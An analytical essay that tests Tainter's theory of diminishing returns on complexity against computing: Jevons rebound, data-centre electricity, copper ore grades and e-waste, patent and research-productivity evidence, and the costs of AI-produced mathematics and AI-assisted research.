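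Another example came from a planning meeting in Tainter's village in New Mexico. A man wanted to put soft-drink machines in offices with only a handful of workers, where they had become profitable because new machines used much less power. The maker of one device claimed that it cut running costs by 46 per cent. If energy use fell by the same proportion, the number of machines would have to rise by 85 per cent to cancel the saving. Tainter did not say whether the number had risen that much. He ended by suggesting that researchers ask where the paradox is not in effect.

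In a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell concluded that in rich countries the direct rebound for driving and home heating, meaning the share of expected energy savings lost because people use more of the same service, is probably below 30 per cent. People with an efficient boiler keep their rooms a little warmer, but only up to a comfortable temperature. Direct rebound leaves out what people do with the money they save. Respondents to a Swedish survey that Tainter mentions said that if they ate less meat, they would spend the savings on travel. The evidence for whole economies is much weaker. In his chapter of the 2008 book, Blake Alcott says that attempts to measure economy-wide rebound had failed. Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded in a 2021 review that it may cancel more than half of the expected savings, which would still leave some.

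Efficiency gains are more likely to backfire in computing than in home heating, because demand for computing seems to have no obvious limit. If each unit of computing had still taken as much electricity in 2018 as in 2010, data centres would have used about 1,260 terawatt-hours, around a twentieth of the world's electricity. Nobody would have built data centres that used that much, so the efficiency gains of the 2010s made most of the computing possible rather than saving 1,000 terawatt-hours in any ordinary sense.

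Jevons's price mechanism is harder to find here, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the world's data centres would have paid about $39 billion for electricity in 2025, while 金融界 puts investment in data centres that year at $565 billion. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of a computation, halving the electricity used lowers the cost by only 5 per cent, and a 5 per cent price cut would hardly double demand. The rebound from energy efficiency alone should therefore be small.

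Chip designers, however, rarely improve energy efficiency alone. Smaller transistors use less power and also make each operation cheaper to buy. Lovins cites an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing fell ten-trillionfold between 1965 and 2025, which can easily explain a vast increase in use. Whether that increase counts as rebound depends on whether the term covers only the effect of the energy saving or the effect of the whole improvement in chips. Tainter's examples mostly fit the broader definition. His word processor, for instance, led him to write more drafts, but not because it used less electricity than a typewriter.

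### AI as a test

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford apply the Jevons paradox to AI. They argue that researchers and companies have concentrated on AI's direct effects, such as the electricity and water that data centres use, and have neglected what happens when AI becomes cheaper and spreads. In their view, better technology alone will not reduce the environmental harm, because the outcome also depends on business incentives, government policy and social habits. They want researchers to combine studies of a product's whole life, from mining to disposal, with economic and social analysis. They do not estimate the size of AI's rebound.

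The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, and that electricity use at data centres built for AI rose by 50 per cent in 2025. Together, these figures imply that people ran at least fifteen times as much AI work, counted in tasks of the same difficulty. This estimate is approximate because those data centres also train new models. The number of active users roughly tripled, so most of the increase came from each person using AI for more work.

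Much of the increase in energy use came from heavier tasks. The IEA calculates that if a simple AI text query replaced every ordinary internet search, those queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use. But generating video or running an agent on a long job can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text query. At a tenfold improvement in efficiency every year, a task that takes a thousand times as much energy as a simple query would need three years to use as little energy as that query does today, and users moved on to the heavier tasks sooner than that.

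AI's total energy use has risen as its efficiency improved, as Jevons would have predicted. Cheaper AI surely accounts for some of the growth. Another part comes from new abilities, such as agents that can finish a day's programming on their own. A company that buys such an agent would probably have bought it even if each step had used somewhat more energy. To measure the rebound, one would need to know how much AI people would use today if it had gained the same abilities without becoming more efficient, and there is no obvious way to find out.

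### Forecasts that overshot

Lovins doubts that electricity demand from computing will grow as fast as many people expect, and the failure of an earlier forecast supports his view. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Lovins says that even senior officials believed this, and that companies built hundreds of power stations that nobody needed. In 2018 data centres used less than 2 per cent of American electricity, and the total was still far below half when desktop computers, phones and networks were included.

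Lovins saw the same thing happening again. By February 2025 companies had asked the operator of the Texas grid to connect 99 gigawatts of new demand, more than its record demand of 85.5 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for 41 of the 99, but developers can request a connection without committing to build anything. Published forecasts of data centres' global electricity use in 2030 differed by a factor of seven. Lovins thought that the efficiency of AI was quadrupling each year, so a power station built to last thirty years might lose its customer long before it had paid for itself.

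Alcott lists Lovins among those who, in the 1980s, accepted that rebound existed but thought it insignificant.

Lovins's estimate that data centres would account for 5 to 10 per cent of the growth in world electricity use this decade fits the 9 per cent of 2025. So does the IEA's forecast, which he thought was on the high side for the United States. The American evidence now goes against him. He pointed out that data centres' share of American electricity rose only from 4.4 to 4.5 per cent in 2024, but the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that American electricity use will grow by close to 2 per cent in 2026, with data centres, air conditioning and industry leading the rise. If the IEA is right that energy per task is falling at least tenfold a year, efficiency has improved faster than Lovins supposed, yet electricity use has still risen.

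Forecasters have erred in the other direction too, since Masanet and colleagues did not foresee in 2020 how much electricity AI would need. Both errors seem to come from the forecast of use. Engineers can project energy per operation a few years ahead with some confidence, but nobody in 1999 knew what people would do with computers in 2020. Lovins's warning about overbuilding is still fair for the 2030s, since the companies paying for the present boom have to keep finding investors. The IEA says that electricity demand will be sensitive to what those investors expect to earn.

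### Chips, metals and waste

Electricity figures for data centres leave out the energy used to make the equipment. For AI processors this is fairly small, because they run day and night. Lovins puts it at perhaps an eighth of the electricity they use directly. For phones, manufacturing accounts for most of the total energy. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, so charging it every day takes between 5 and 6 kilowatt-hours a year. One of Nvidia's Rubin chips, drawing about 2 kilowatts, uses that much in under three hours. Apple reports that around 80 per cent of an iPhone's lifetime emissions come from its manufacture.

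Saving energy therefore works differently for phones and AI chips. Keeping a phone for six years instead of three nearly halves its annual footprint, which is why the permacomputing movement values old hardware. An old AI chip may waste more electricity than was used to make it, and Lovins reports that Nvidia's chief executive has suggested retiring chips less than two years old so that newer ones can use their electricity. If owners replaced their chips twice as often, the energy used to make them would rise from an eighth to a quarter of the energy the chips use.

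Much of the manufacturing of digital hardware happens in a few places. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, uses 8 or 9 per cent of Taiwan's electricity. Territorial statistics include all of that electricity in Taiwan's total, wherever the chips end up.

Chips and phones also contain an unusual range of materials. Girard and colleagues put the number of chemical elements in a phone at up to 50. The European Chemical Society counts about 30, and other lists are longer, depending on whether they include traces. Most of the elements are present in tiny amounts. The US Geological Survey calculated that discarded mobile phones contained, on average, about 16 grams of copper, 0.35 grams of silver, 0.034 grams of gold and 0.015 grams of palladium each. Gold ore commonly holds a gram or two per tonne, so miners had to dig 17 to 34 kilograms of ore for the gold in one phone.

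Falling ore grades make this worse over time. Girard and colleagues give copper grades of 1.8 and 0.8, which must be percentages, because the US Geological Survey says the large deposits that supply most of the world's copper typically contain from about 0.2 per cent copper to a little over 1 per cent. Grades have fallen, though today's average is probably nearer 0.6 per cent than 0.8.

| Copper in the ore | Ore needed for one tonne of copper |
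|---|---|
| 1.8% | 56 tonnes |
| 0.8% | 125 tonnes |
| 0.6% | 167 tonnes |
| 0.4% | 250 tonnes |

As the ore grade falls, miners have to dig, crush and grind more rock for each tonne of copper, so the energy used per tonne tends to rise. This is a clear case of diminishing returns, which Tainter also used mining to illustrate in 1988. But part of the decline in grade reflects progress. Bigger trucks and better chemistry made it worthwhile to mine rock that earlier miners had left in the ground, so the average grade would have fallen even if plenty of rich ore had remained.

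Digital technology also accounts for little of the demand for copper. The copper industry's usual figure for data centres is about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. If that holds for AI data centres, the 50 gigawatts of large AI projects would need about 1.4 million tonnes over the years they take to build, or about 6 per cent of one year's world mine production. Power lines, buildings, motors and cars use far more. Girard and colleagues are right about the trend for copper, but computing is a minor reason for it. Their argument is stronger for rarer metals such as gallium and indium, which have few large uses outside electronics.

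The metals end up as waste, and most of them cannot be recovered. The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor 2024* reports that people threw away 62 million tonnes of electrical and electronic goods in 2022, of which 22 per cent was documented as recycled. It projects 82 million tonnes by 2030. The 2022 total includes washing machines, vacuum cleaners and electric toys, so much of it is unrelated to computing. Phones, computers and routers made up 4.6 million tonnes, and screens, including televisions, another 5.9 million.

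A tonne of old phones holds about 300 grams of gold, well over a hundred times as much as a tonne of typical gold ore. Recyclers can recover the gold and copper profitably if they can get hold of the phones. They mostly do not recover the rare metals, which are spread so thinly among dozens of others that separating them costs more than they are worth. Tainter would call this variety complexity, and it makes the waste hard to use. Recycling meets only about 1 per cent of demand for the rare earths.

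### Savings elsewhere

Digital technology may use energy itself and still reduce the total, if it saves enough in other places. Steffen Lange, Johanna Pohl and Tilman Santarius examined this in *Digitalization and energy consumption* (2020). They distinguished four effects:

- People use energy to make, run and dispose of digital equipment.
- Digital tools help other activities to use less energy.
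- Digital tools make workers more productive, so the economy grows and uses more energy.
- Spending shifts from goods towards services, which need less energy.

They concluded from theory and earlier studies that the equipment and the extra growth have so far added more energy use than the savings and the shift to services have removed. Much of that conclusion depends on the growth effect, which is the hardest to estimate because economists disagree about how much of recent growth to credit to computers. Extra energy use from higher incomes also does not show that returns have fallen in Tainter's sense.

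The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as adjusting industrial processes, could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3 per cent of the energy that reaches final users. Economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by between 1 and 4 per cent in the same year, and data centres would add a little under 1 per cent, based on the projection for 2030. Together, these estimates imply that AI could leave energy use anywhere from about 1 per cent lower to 2 per cent higher. The saving is the least certain part because it depends on firms and governments removing the remaining obstacles. The IEA adds that energy policy and energy technology will matter far more than any economic growth from AI.

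Digital technology can look much better in single projects. Lovins describes a campus in Kansas where a new building-management system cut energy use by 16 per cent and paid for itself in two years. Buildings use nearly three-quarters of American electricity, so the same saving in every building would cut the country's electricity use by about 12 per cent. Data centres use 4.5 per cent. But this is a large extrapolation from one campus, which presumably had waste worth removing.

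Lovins also describes an effect that other estimates mostly leave out. Oil and gas companies are among the heaviest users of AI. By the estimates he cites, it could raise the yield of their wells by 10 to 20 per cent and lower their costs by 8 to 20 per cent. Cheaper fuel leads people to burn more of it, and the resulting emissions could exceed all the emissions AI saves. He says almost nobody is studying this.

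Working from home is probably the best-studied case. In a 2020 review of 39 studies, Andrew Hook and colleagues found that 26 reported a reduction in energy use and eight reported an increase or no effect. The more rigorous studies tended to find smaller savings. Commuters can also undo the savings years later, for example by moving farther from work. Someone who lives 20 kilometres from work and drives there five days a week covers 200 kilometres. Working from home two days a week cuts this to 120. If she then moves to a cheaper house 35 kilometres away, her three round trips come to 210 kilometres, and she also heats a home office.

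### What would count for or against Tainter

Tainter's claim is about the energy a society needs to organise itself, so a rise in data-centre electricity use is not enough to support it. Computers have taken over work once done by clerks, typists, couriers and branch offices, which needed heated buildings and transport. If computers use less energy than all of that did, society needs less energy to organise itself even as data centres use more electricity. A test would take a service that people still recognise, such as income tax collection, and compare all the energy it used before and after it went online, including the energy used by taxpayers' laptops as well as the tax office's servers. If the online service used more energy and taxpayers were no better served, that would be strong evidence for Tainter.

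Some computing deals with problems that computing created, such as spam, intruders and AI-generated fakes. As in Tainter's arms races, people end up roughly where they started, with more equipment to run. If such work made up a large and growing share of what data centres do, it would fit his spiral closely, but operators do not publish the breakdown.

Other computing grows because it is cheap and people enjoy it, which fits awkwardly with Tainter's view that people dislike complexity and take it on when a problem forces them to. Yet in the 2008 foreword he wrote that when a valued resource becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it. The !Kung and the Russian peasants in his other work, by contrast, chose rest over extra output. The two views are compatible if people resist complexity that takes effort but welcome consumption that does not. In that case streaming and video generation count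 as consumption, and their electricity use is weak evidence of how much energy problem solving requires. If they account for most of the growth, the computing researchers' cornucopian loop, in which spare capacity leads to new uses, describes data centres better than Tainter's spiral does.

His foreword also describes a case in which resource use fell. In 1992 Albuquerque discovered that the aquifer beneath it held much less water than the city had planned on, and it introduced conservation measures, including fines for excessive use. Residents cut back so much that the water utility ran short of income and raised its rates, which gave them a reason to keep saving. By 2005 the city was using less water than in any year since 1985, although its population had grown by a third. Tainter concluded that efficiency reduces total use only if it is not allowed to make use cheaper. For data centres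 that would mean a tax on electricity that rises as chips improve, and he thought such taxes politically impossible in the United States. The tax would also have to be large, because if electricity is a tenth of the cost of computing, even doubling its price would make computing only 10 per cent more expensive.

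## Whether problem solving is yielding less, and what AI changes

Tainter's theory covers what people get from complexity as well as the energy and ore it requires. He believes that industrial countries get less and less from each addition to their schools, laboratories and hospitals. Unlike the Romans, these countries kept records that allow a rough check of this claim.

### Schools and hospitals

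In 1924 the Soviet economist S. G. Strumilin estimated how much each year of school added to a worker's skills. The first two years added 14.5 per cent each, the third 8 per cent, and the fourth, fifth and sixth only 4 to 5 per cent each. Tainter correctly cites this as evidence of declining marginal returns, because each figure is the gain from one more year.

The sixth year of school was still worth having, though. Someone who expects to work for forty years and stays at school for one more gives up 2.5 per cent of that time, but the other thirty-nine years are then worth 4 to 5 per cent more. After subtracting the lost year, the gain is worth about three-quarters of a year's work, far more than one pupil's share of a teacher's time. Strumilin's workers had diminishing returns to schooling but were well short of the point where more of it would have left them worse off.

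Tainter also uses the economist Fritz Machlup's figures on what American education cost in 1957–58. Machlup counted the income that parents gave up to look after small children as a cost of education at home. Per head, a year of college cost about 10.7 times as much as a year at home before school. (Tainter calls this an increase of 1,075 per cent, but it is about 970 per cent. He made the same mistake with Parkinson's figures on Admiralty officials.) To tell whether college gave a lower return, we would also need to know what the college year was worth.

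Tainter calculated that the productivity of American health care fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1930 and 1982. He measured productivity as life expectancy divided by the percentage of national output spent on health. This average return is a strange measure because it attributes every year of life to health care.

The index also falls whenever spending grows by a larger proportion than life expectancy. Health spending tripled as a share of output over the period, so Americans would have had to live three times as long, to about 180, for the index to stay constant.

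The marginal return is the years of life gained for each extra percentage point of spending. Approximate official figures are enough to estimate it.

| United States | Life expectancy (years) | Health spending (% of output) | Tainter's index | Years gained per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 59.7 | 3.5 | 17.1 | – |
| 1960 | 69.7 | 5.3 | 13.2 | 5.6 |
| 1982 | 74.5 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
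| 2024 | 79.0 | 18.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

Tainter seems to have been right about the direction, though his index was the wrong measure. The years gained per extra point fell by more than 80 per cent after 1960, a steeper drop than in his index. The figure for 1930 to 1960 is probably too high, since cleaner water, better food and safer work also lengthened lives in those decades.

Tainter's explanation is that researchers first conquered the diseases that were cheapest to conquer. He writes that the basic research that led to penicillin cost no more than $20,000, and that the remaining illnesses are harder to cure. But people in Japan and much of western Europe live several years longer than Americans, and their countries spend roughly 10 to 12 per cent of their output on health. Much of the extra American spending must therefore go on something other than longer life. Some of it relieves pain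 or helps people to walk, which the table doesn't measure. Some goes on high prices and on the staff who handle insurance claims. Tainter could fairly call the claims staff a cost of complexity, but they have nothing to do with how hard the remaining diseases are to cure.

### Inventors and their patents

Tainter also used patents as a measure of what research produces. His 2006 article charts a fall in American patent applications per unit of research from 1942 to 1958. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer quotes a 50-country survey from the 1988 book, in which inventions per scientist and engineer fell almost everywhere between the late 1960s and the late 1970s.

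Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010) analyzed US patent office records in *Complexity and the productivity of innovation* and concluded that innovation may not stay as productive as economists and political leaders assume. Gilbert's *The End of Invention?*, an account of a later lecture, reports that Tainter and his colleagues examined three million patents. In the mid-1970s, individuals or small groups commonly filed patents. Since then, teams have grown much larger and patents per inventor have fallen steeply.

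If an inventor who used to patent one idea a year joins two others, and together they produce two patents a year, patents per inventor fall from one to two-thirds. If the three had produced three patents, the ratio would not have changed, so larger teams do not lower it by themselves.

The decline also affects newer industries. In his lecture slides, *The Fundamental Question of Sustainability*, Tainter lists information technology among the sectors where the productivity of innovation is declining, along with drugs, energy, nanotechnology and biotechnology. If returns are falling even in a young field, the cause cannot only be that engineers have used up the good ideas in older technologies.

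Jones (2005) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that one reason is the accumulation of knowledge, which leaves each generation of inventors with more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by studying longer and specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists need teams. Jones later found that inventors' age at first invention was rising. Strumilin's extra years of school and Tainter's larger teams are therefore both responses to the growing amount there is to learn.

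Patents are a poor measure of ideas, however, and Tainter admits that using them is controversial. Some firms keep their inventions secret, and others split one invention into several patents to hinder rivals. A patent count also gives a new antibiotic the same weight as a bottle cap. Patents can make research look better than it is. Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond Patents* cites work by Anne-Marie Knott of Washington University, who found that corporate revenue per dollar of research had fallen by 65 per cent in thirty years while patenting boomed.

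Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to the patent evidence in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched patents to all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Among firms listed on the stock market, patents per dollar of research fell, as earlier researchers had found. Among all firms, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. Measures that give more weight to important patents also rose, even among listed firms. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 per cent, so studies that looked mainly at manufacturers covered a shrinking part of invention.

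Patents per inventor and patents per dollar can move in opposite directions if firms now name more people on each patent. Inventors in the 1970s may have had technicians who were not named on their patents. If so, part of the decline that Tainter found in patents per inventor comes from a change in who gets credit. Nobody seems to have measured how large that part is.

Fort and colleagues also estimated that a firm that doubled its research spending got about 20 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 39 per cent more in the 2010s. They warn that these estimates do not prove cause and effect. If the estimates are roughly right, they partly support both sides. Returns diminish at any given time, since doubling spending brings much less than double the patents, but the gain from extra spending has risen over forty years.

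Tainter's lecture also gives an example that does not depend on patents. Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, said in 2011 that more than $700 billion of extra spending on weapons and research over ten years had brought only modest gains in military capability. This seems to conflict with Tainter's view in 2006 that information technology was saving the armed forces money. Both could be true if guided bombs save money but the aircraft that carry them do not.

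### Eighteen times as many researchers

Computer chips allow a better test, because engineers have recorded their progress for half a century. The number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so with steady growth it has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its old level. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) gives the fall as about 6.8 per cent a year. The 2020 paper also reports declines in farming and medicine.

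This is close to what Tainter predicted, and unlike his health index, it has a clear output. The main objection is that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, so a researcher who helps raise the number of transistors from two thousand to four thousand counts the same as one who helps raise it from two billion to four billion. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the work, asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark.

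The choice makes a large difference. Density that doubles every two years grows about two-million-fold in 42 years, and so does the number of transistors added each year. Because the number of researchers grew only eighteenfold, each one added more than 100,000 times as many transistors a year by the end of the period, so by that measure research has become far more productive.

Neither yardstick measures how much people benefit from chips, which is what matters for Tainter's theory. A phone with twice the transistors is better but not twice as useful, which is a reason to measure progress in percentages. But far more people now own devices that contain chips, so each doubling benefits more users than the last. As with software, a larger market can make a harder discovery worth its cost.

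Fort and colleagues object to a different step in the argument, where Bloom and colleagues compare research with the growth of the whole economy. In the data that Fort and colleagues use, research spending has tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. That shows ideas getting harder to find only if nothing else affects growth. Fort and colleagues found that firms whose patents grew faster still became more productive, and that this link has not weakened, so something else was pulling growth down. They do not establish what it was, but they mention market structure and regulation among the possibilities. If regulation turned out to be responsible, Tainter could claim the result as a cost of complexity.

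Ecological economists have looked at longer periods. P2P Foundation's *Impact of Resource Depletion on the Economy* summarises a paper that tested Tainter's principle on productivity figures from 1750 to 2015. The paper found that computers and the internet did not make up for the fading of an earlier wave of invention, which included electricity and the car. Menegat (2024), in *Energy, urbanization, and complexity*, also argues that innovation in capitalist economies has followed one long S-shaped wave over the past two centuries. But when an S-shaped curve flattens, it is easy to conclude that growth is ending even if a second curve is about to begin. Data that stop in 2015 also don't cover recent AI.

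### What an AI result costs

In his lecture, Tainter quotes the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who wrote in 1963 that science had grown by five powers of ten and could not grow by another two because there would not be enough people to do it. AI removes that limit, since a company can run as many copies of a model as it has chips and electricity for. It also lightens the burden of knowledge, because each human specialist has to go to school, while a developer trains a model once and copies it.

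Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of what AI can do. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than were resolved in total from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to one of its models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took about three hours of computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model tried nearly eleven problems for every result, so if failures cost as much as successes, each result cost between $1,100 and $11,000. A mathematician who earned $100,000 a year and proved one such theorem every year would cost between nine and ninety times as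 much per result. Counting only the problems that the model solved in full raises its cost per result by about 60 per cent.

Energy matters more to Tainter than money. Leech and colleagues do not estimate the energy used, but if electricity is a tenth of the cost and a kilowatt-hour costs 8 cents, each result took between about 1,400 and 14,000 kilowatt-hours. The upper figure is a little more than the electricity an American home uses in a year. An average American uses about 81,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year in all forms, so a mathematician probably uses more energy in a year than the model used to produce its theorem, even counting the fuel burned to generate the electricity.

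These sums leave out some large costs. At least one result, a partial proof of the Riemann hypothesis that now looks modest beside the full one, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and presumably took far more computing. The sums also leave out the cost of creating the model. If that were $5 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would come to $13 million for each of the 372 results, but only $5 per person if a billion people also used the model for other things. The average cost of an AI theorem therefore depends mostly on how much the model is used for other things.

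In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, and that anyone who harps on this misunderstands how mathematics works. He mentions a faster method for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. With the exponent he gives, it would save less than one step in a trillion on a billion data points. Still, he has no doubt that some of the new ideas would have practical value once mathematicians understood them.

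Most of the remaining work is understanding the proofs. OpenAI released 722 papers, and if an expert needed a month to absorb each one, reading them all would take sixty years of work. Proof-checking software can confirm that a proof is correct, but it does not explain why the theorem is true or what else the method is good for. OpenAI saved the work of finding the proofs but left much of the work of using them to others, as the software industry does with its customers. Other models could do some of the reading, a possibility Aaronson mentions without much enthusiasm.

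The model could not solve the remaining 3,600 or so problems in about three hours each. Giving it more time would bring some more results, surely at a higher price. djbinder's list will also run short. At 32 every six months, the other 68 would last about thirteen months, and the pace will probably slow before then because the hardest problems tend to remain unsolved longest. Tainter describes the same pattern of solving easy problems first, but over centuries rather than months.

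### Research and software work

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check the answers. Most research takes place inside organisations, where it is harder to say what counts as a result.

A company learns little about its returns by counting the research tasks its AI agents finish unless it also counts the cost. Suppose the agents finish half the tasks researchers give them, up from a quarter six months earlier, and each researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

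Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year. Suppose also that a researcher costs the company $4,000 a day in salary, shares and office space. The AI then adds 60 per cent to the cost, so the researcher has to get at least 60 per cent more done to keep the return per dollar from falling. The break-even point is lower if the company runs its own models for less than it charges customers. The task figures do not show whether researchers reach it, because they give success rates on tasks rather than the amount of work done or the number of discoveries made.

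The rise in the success rate is just as ambiguous. If spending per researcher doubled over the same six months, the agents' success per dollar did not improve.

Software companies have the same problem, although outsiders can at least count their releases. Suppose AI raises the amount of code a company's programmers write by 180 per cent but its releases by only 30 per cent.

The programmers then write 2.8 times as much code as before and make 1.3 times as many releases. Releases per line of code fall by more than half, and each extra line brings only a sixth as many releases as an average line did before. These figures alone don't show diminishing returns in Tainter's sense, because the relevant cost is the programmers' time and the price of the AI, not the number of lines. If the programmers work the same hours and the AI adds 20 per cent to the total cost, releases per dollar rise by about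 8 per cent.

A simple model explains how so much extra code could lead to so few extra releases. Suppose that writing code is 36 per cent of the work of a release, and the rest is planning, testing, reviewing and talking to customers. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast and the other work takes as long as before, a team can release 30 per cent more. Even if AI made writing code instant, the team could release only 56 per cent more. Returns to speeding up one stage diminish quickly, and the remaining work is mostly the coordination that Tainter associates with complexity. AI could speed up coordination too, but it would have to do something other than write code.

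More releases don't necessarily bring more benefit, either. If people download no more software than before, some of the extra releases may be competing for the same users, as the armies of early modern Europe competed for the same territory.

### A higher curve or a different shape

An invention can raise the returns on complexity without ending their decline. In the earlier worked example, the total benefit from a complexity of C was 20C − C², and the eleventh unit was the first to reduce the total. Suppose an invention changes the formula to 40C − C². The eighth unit now adds 25 instead of 5, and the twenty-first is the first to reduce the total. The society has moved to a higher curve, but each unit still adds 2 less than the one before.

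The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten observed that science, unlike farming or mining, occasionally produces a discovery that opens up a new set of discoveries. Tainter allows for such breakthroughs, since his seventh strategy is to hope for them. They would undermine his theory only if they kept coming without costing more each time.

If AI doubled every chip researcher's output once, it would make up for about ten years of the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured, after which productivity would be back where it started. To cancel the decline permanently, AI would have to raise researchers' output by about another 15 per cent every two years.

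AI development itself shows unusually regular diminishing returns in *pretraining*, the stage in which developers first train a language model to predict text. They measure the model's errors as *loss*. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing lowered the loss by only about 11 per cent.

Yet progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. In nine months it fell as far as it would have in more than five years at the old rate.

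This record shows benefits but not costs, because it tracks the loss by release date rather than by the computing or money each model took. If OpenAI spent seven times as much or more, the return on its spending may not have improved.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the change comes from a backlog clearing. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power took effect together. Two years at the old rate would account for only 0.044 of the fall of about 0.12. But the old rate was slow partly because of the delay, so the backlog may explain more than that. If it explains most of the fall, the curve should flatten again once the backlog is gone.

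Loss may also be the wrong measure of benefit. Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note on the mismatch between loss and capability. Two broad indices of what models can do have not broken their trends as the loss has. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use a longer output. For Tainter's purposes, what a model can do is much closer to a benefit than how well it predicts text, so the sevenfold figure probably overstates the gain.

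Commenters on LessWrong have tried to separate jumps in AI capability from lasting changes in its trend. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, possibly because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. If this is right, both companies moved to the same faster trend, which could have happened without AI helping with research. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep fitted the data well. Both analyses are informal and rest on a few data points, so a few more models could change their conclusions.

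Gwern Branwen's essay *long stagnation* argues that one field can grow dramatically while returns fall across the whole economy. To reverse the overall trend, growth in that field would have to make up for shortfalls everywhere else. Mathematics is a tiny part of any economy. Software is much larger, but AI would have to speed up much more of the work than writing code.

AI helps to produce its own successor, which could make it different from earlier inventions. Steam engines also did this for a time, by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal, until improvements to the engine became hard to find. Suppose that each new generation of AI takes 50 per cent more research than the last because the easy ideas have gone. If each generation also doubles the research done per dollar, the next one costs a quarter less and returns rise. If each generation raises research per dollar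 by only 30 per cent, the next one costs about 15 per cent more, and Tainter's pattern of diminishing returns continues at a much higher level.

The companies that train these models have the figures needed to decide between the two cases. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because that evidence could have helped competitors. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant.
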